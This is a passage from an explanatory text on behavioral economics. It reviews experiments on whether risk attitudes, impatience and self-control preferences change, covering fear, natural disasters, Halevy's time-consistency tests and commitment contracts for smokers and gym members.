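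Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear was responsible. They tested this on 249 students at Northwestern University, about half of whom first watched a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. The scene contained no information about the lottery or the students' own finances. The average risk premium was $672, or 27%, higher among students who watched it. Among students who disliked horror films, the premium was $3,256 for those who watched the scene and $2,124 for those who didn't. Among the rest, the figures were $2,437 and $2,435.

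The researchers excluded 27 students who stopped the film in its first minute. This makes the two groups less comparable, but probably makes the effect look smaller, since the most frightened students are missing.

The film experiment is better evidence than the bank survey that people's attitude to risk can change while their expectations stay the same. But we can't be sure that the film changed students' utilities. Guiso and colleagues allow that fear may instead make bad outcomes more salient. A frightened student might know that the chance of an empty door is 50% and still decide as though it were 60%. As with the bets in the static theory, we observe only the combined effect of people's utilities and the probabilities they act on.

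Fear is also temporary, so a defender of fixed values can say that people have always preferred safety when frightened, just as Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted salt while they were short of sodium. A change that outlasted the fear would be harder to explain this way. But the students answered the questions straight after the film, and Guiso and colleagues couldn't find out how long the effect of the 2008 crash lasted because the euro crisis soon followed.

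### Floods and earthquakes

Natural disasters frighten people too, but they may also change people's beliefs. In *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, Cameron and Shah (2015) had randomly selected people in rural Indonesia play games of chance for real money. Those who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake were more risk-averse. They also thought they now faced a greater risk of another disaster, and Cameron and Shah conclude that this belief made them more cautious. If so, these people are like the investor in the third row of the table, and their values needn't have changed.

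The 2011 earthquake in Japan had the opposite effect. Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, used national surveys that had questioned the same people before and after it. The main question, given in the online appendix, was how much people would pay for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning ¥100,000. Men who had experienced the earthquake more intensely became more willing to take risks, and they also gambled more. The effect was almost as large five years later. The researchers found no such pattern among women.

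The two studies differ in design as well as results. In an earlier draft, Hanaoka and colleagues objected that previous studies had collected data only after a disaster, and people in the worst-hit places might have been different to begin with. For example, cautious people may be more likely to stay in a village that often floods. Following the same people over time removes any difference that was there all along.

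Fear of another disaster can't explain the Japanese result, because background risk should have made the men more cautious. A defender of fixed values could suggest that the men saw less background risk after the earthquake, because they thought it had released the strain in the ground and made another large one less likely. We could test this by asking them, as Cameron and Shah did in Indonesia. But this still wouldn't explain why women's attitudes didn't change, unless women drew a different conclusion from the same earthquake.

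This seems the hardest of the findings on risk to reconcile with fixed values, because the change lasted for years and also affected people's behavior. But the effect was found only in men, which is a reason for some caution, since dividing a sample into groups gives researchers more chances of finding an effect by luck.

### Three ways to become impatient

Stated odds have no exact equivalent for delay, because nobody can guarantee that a later payment will arrive. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, reduced this problem by using weekly economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia, where students could collect their money without making a special trip. He asked how much they would need to be paid in order to wait a week for $100. Each student gave three answers:

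- A, given in week 0, about being paid in week 0 or week 1;
- B, given in week 0, about being paid in week 4 or week 5;
- C, given in week 4, about being paid in week 4 or week 5.

If A equals B, the student's preferences are stationary, so a week's wait matters equally whether it starts now or later. If A equals C, the preferences are time-invariant, so the student is as impatient in week 4 as in week 0. If B equals C, the student is time-consistent and sticks to the earlier plan. Any two of these equalities imply the third.

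Many economists had assumed time invariance without testing it. They asked only for A and B, and when the two differed, they inferred that the person would later break a plan. Halevy also asked for C, so he could check that inference.

The table gives an invented example of each pattern and the share of students who fitted it. The first experiment had 117 usable subjects and a gap of four weeks, and the second had 59 and a gap of five weeks. The "strict" columns count any difference between answers, and the "lenient" columns ignore differences of $1, the smallest step on the list of choices.

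| Pattern | Example (A, B, C) | First, strict | First, lenient | Second, strict | Second, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | $103, $103, $103 | 35% | 48% | 37% | 46% |
| Only A = C | $105, $102, $105 | 10% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Only A = B | $103, $103, $106 | 21% | 21% | 20% | 17% |
| Only B = C | $105, $102, $102 | 13% | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| None equal | $104, $102, $106 | 21% | 10% | 27% | 15% |

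The example in the second row is like Gruber and Koszegi's smoker, who always gives extra weight to the present and so breaks plans. On the strict count, only 3 students in the first experiment and 5 in the second fitted this description; the others in that row were less impatient about immediate payments than about later ones. About twice as many students were in the third row. Their impatience had risen or fallen by week 4, which an experiment on a single day could not have revealed.

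These students had changed how they ranked the same dated payments, so their values may well have changed. But people usually want money for what it buys, and a student whose rent is due in week 4 has a reason to become impatient that week. Halevy found some support for this explanation. In the first experiment, 25 students took the early $100 every time in week 0 or in week 4, as they might if they were short of cash. Only 4 of them were time-invariant. Excluding all 25 raises the share of time-consistent students from 48% to 55% on the strict count. Even then, 15 of the 53 remaining students with stationary preferences changed their answer between week 0 and week 4.

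The students in the fourth row kept to their plans even though A and B differed. Halevy suggests that some didn't trust the experimenter at first, so they wanted $100 immediately if they could get it, but thought a payment that arrived in week 4 would probably also arrive in week 5. Others may have expected to miss tutorials late in the term. Both explanations involve only beliefs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity, so he would see nothing wrong with these students' choices.

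We could get closer to fundamental preferences by asking about something people care about directly, such as unpleasant work. Halevy discusses a study by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, who found that people were inconsistent about effort but consistent about money. He doubts the comparison because the participants planned their effort in a laboratory but made their later decisions online.

### Telling a change from a careless answer

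Halevy's lenient count raised the number of students in the first row of his first experiment from 41 to 56 and cut the number in the last row from 24 to 12. Many apparent changes in attitude were therefore no bigger than a dollar. People also answer differently because they are tired, distracted or close to indifferent. Researchers who follow the same people for years have to separate this measurement error from real change.

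Suppose error accounts for half the variation in people's answers. Even if nobody's attitude ever changed, the correlation between two surveys would be only 0.5, where 1 would mean a perfect match. To estimate the error, we could ask the same question twice within a week, before attitudes have much time to change. If the correlation is 0.5 after a week and 0.4 after a year, the correlation between people's underlying attitudes a year apart is about 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Attitudes have then changed somewhat, but much less than the raw correlation of 0.4 suggests.

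This correction fails if people remember what they said a week earlier. Their answers then match too well, so we underestimate the error and mistake some of it for real change. A third survey provides another check. Random error lowers the correlation by the same amount whether the surveys are one year apart or five, but if attitudes are drifting, the correlation should keep falling as the gap grows.

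The Italian survey contained a lot of error. Its two measures of risk aversion had a correlation of only 0.12 in 2007, though this is partly because they cover different things. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average over 666 people, so they can't easily explain why the average premium more than doubled, but they make it hard to tell which individuals changed. Guiso and colleagues found that customers who had become more cautious about investing sold risky assets faster after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, at 5.2% a month compared with 2.1% for the others. This suggests that the answers were somewhat informative, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.089).

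### Paying to be held to a plan

People who restrict their own future choices seem to expect that they will later want something different, so economists have offered people contracts that impose such restrictions. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers a six-month savings account. Smokers got their deposits back if they then passed a urine test for nicotine; otherwise the money went to charity. A smoker who was sure of quitting anyway would gain nothing from the account.

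Of the smokers who received the offer, 11% accepted. Smokers who received it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 3 / 0.11 = 27 points. The effect was still there in surprise tests at 12 months, when there was no longer any money at stake. The contract may have reduced the smokers' desire for cigarettes, but Becker and Murphy would expect the same result from fixed tastes, because months without smoking would have run down the stock of past smoking. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, which sells commitment contracts online, and Zinman was one of its advisers, as Giné and colleagues disclosed.)

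We can't conclude that the other 89% expected no conflict, since some may have wanted to quit but feared losing their deposit. A later experiment with 1,248 members of an American gym showed that we also can't be sure everyone who accepts such a contract foresees a conflict.

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym often enough in the next four weeks. The conditional payment can't leave anyone with more money, but 64% chose it when the condition was at least 8 visits, 49% when it was 12, and 32% when it was 16. The researchers then offered $80 only if people went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who accepted a condition to go more also accepted one to go less.

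Nobody who wants help with self-control has a reason to accept both kinds of contract. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudge what such contracts are worth to them. When hardly anyone should accept a contract, these errors raise the number who do rather than cancelling out. Suppose a contract would leave everyone $5 worse off, and each person is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its value by $10. Half of them will accept it. The people who make the largest errors will also tend to accept both kinds, which fits the positive correlation the researchers found between accepting one and accepting the other.

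Carrera and colleagues measured the foreseen conflict in another way. Suppose a woman expects to go to the gym 8 times. An extra 10 cents per visit would earn her 80 cents, so the offer is worth about that much to her if she trusts her future self. If she would give up $1 for it, she values being encouraged to go more often at 20 cents. The average participant valued an extra visit by their future self at $1.78. This is evidence that people foresaw a conflict, but how much they valued extra visits had little connection with whether they accepted the contracts.

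Some participants had first received information about their past visits and a warning that members tended to overestimate how often they would go. This raised the value they placed on being made to go more often, but fewer of them accepted contracts to do so. They may have realised that they would probably miss the target and lose the $80.

Even people who foresee a conflict may underestimate it. In Gruber and Koszegi's model, β is the weight on future utility. Carrera and colleagues estimated participants' β at 0.55, but the participants expected their future selves to act as though it were 0.84.

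Practice may make people's choices more informative. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan. In that study, workers who accepted commitment contracts also tended to show other signs of time inconsistency, but only after they had been offered the contracts repeatedly.
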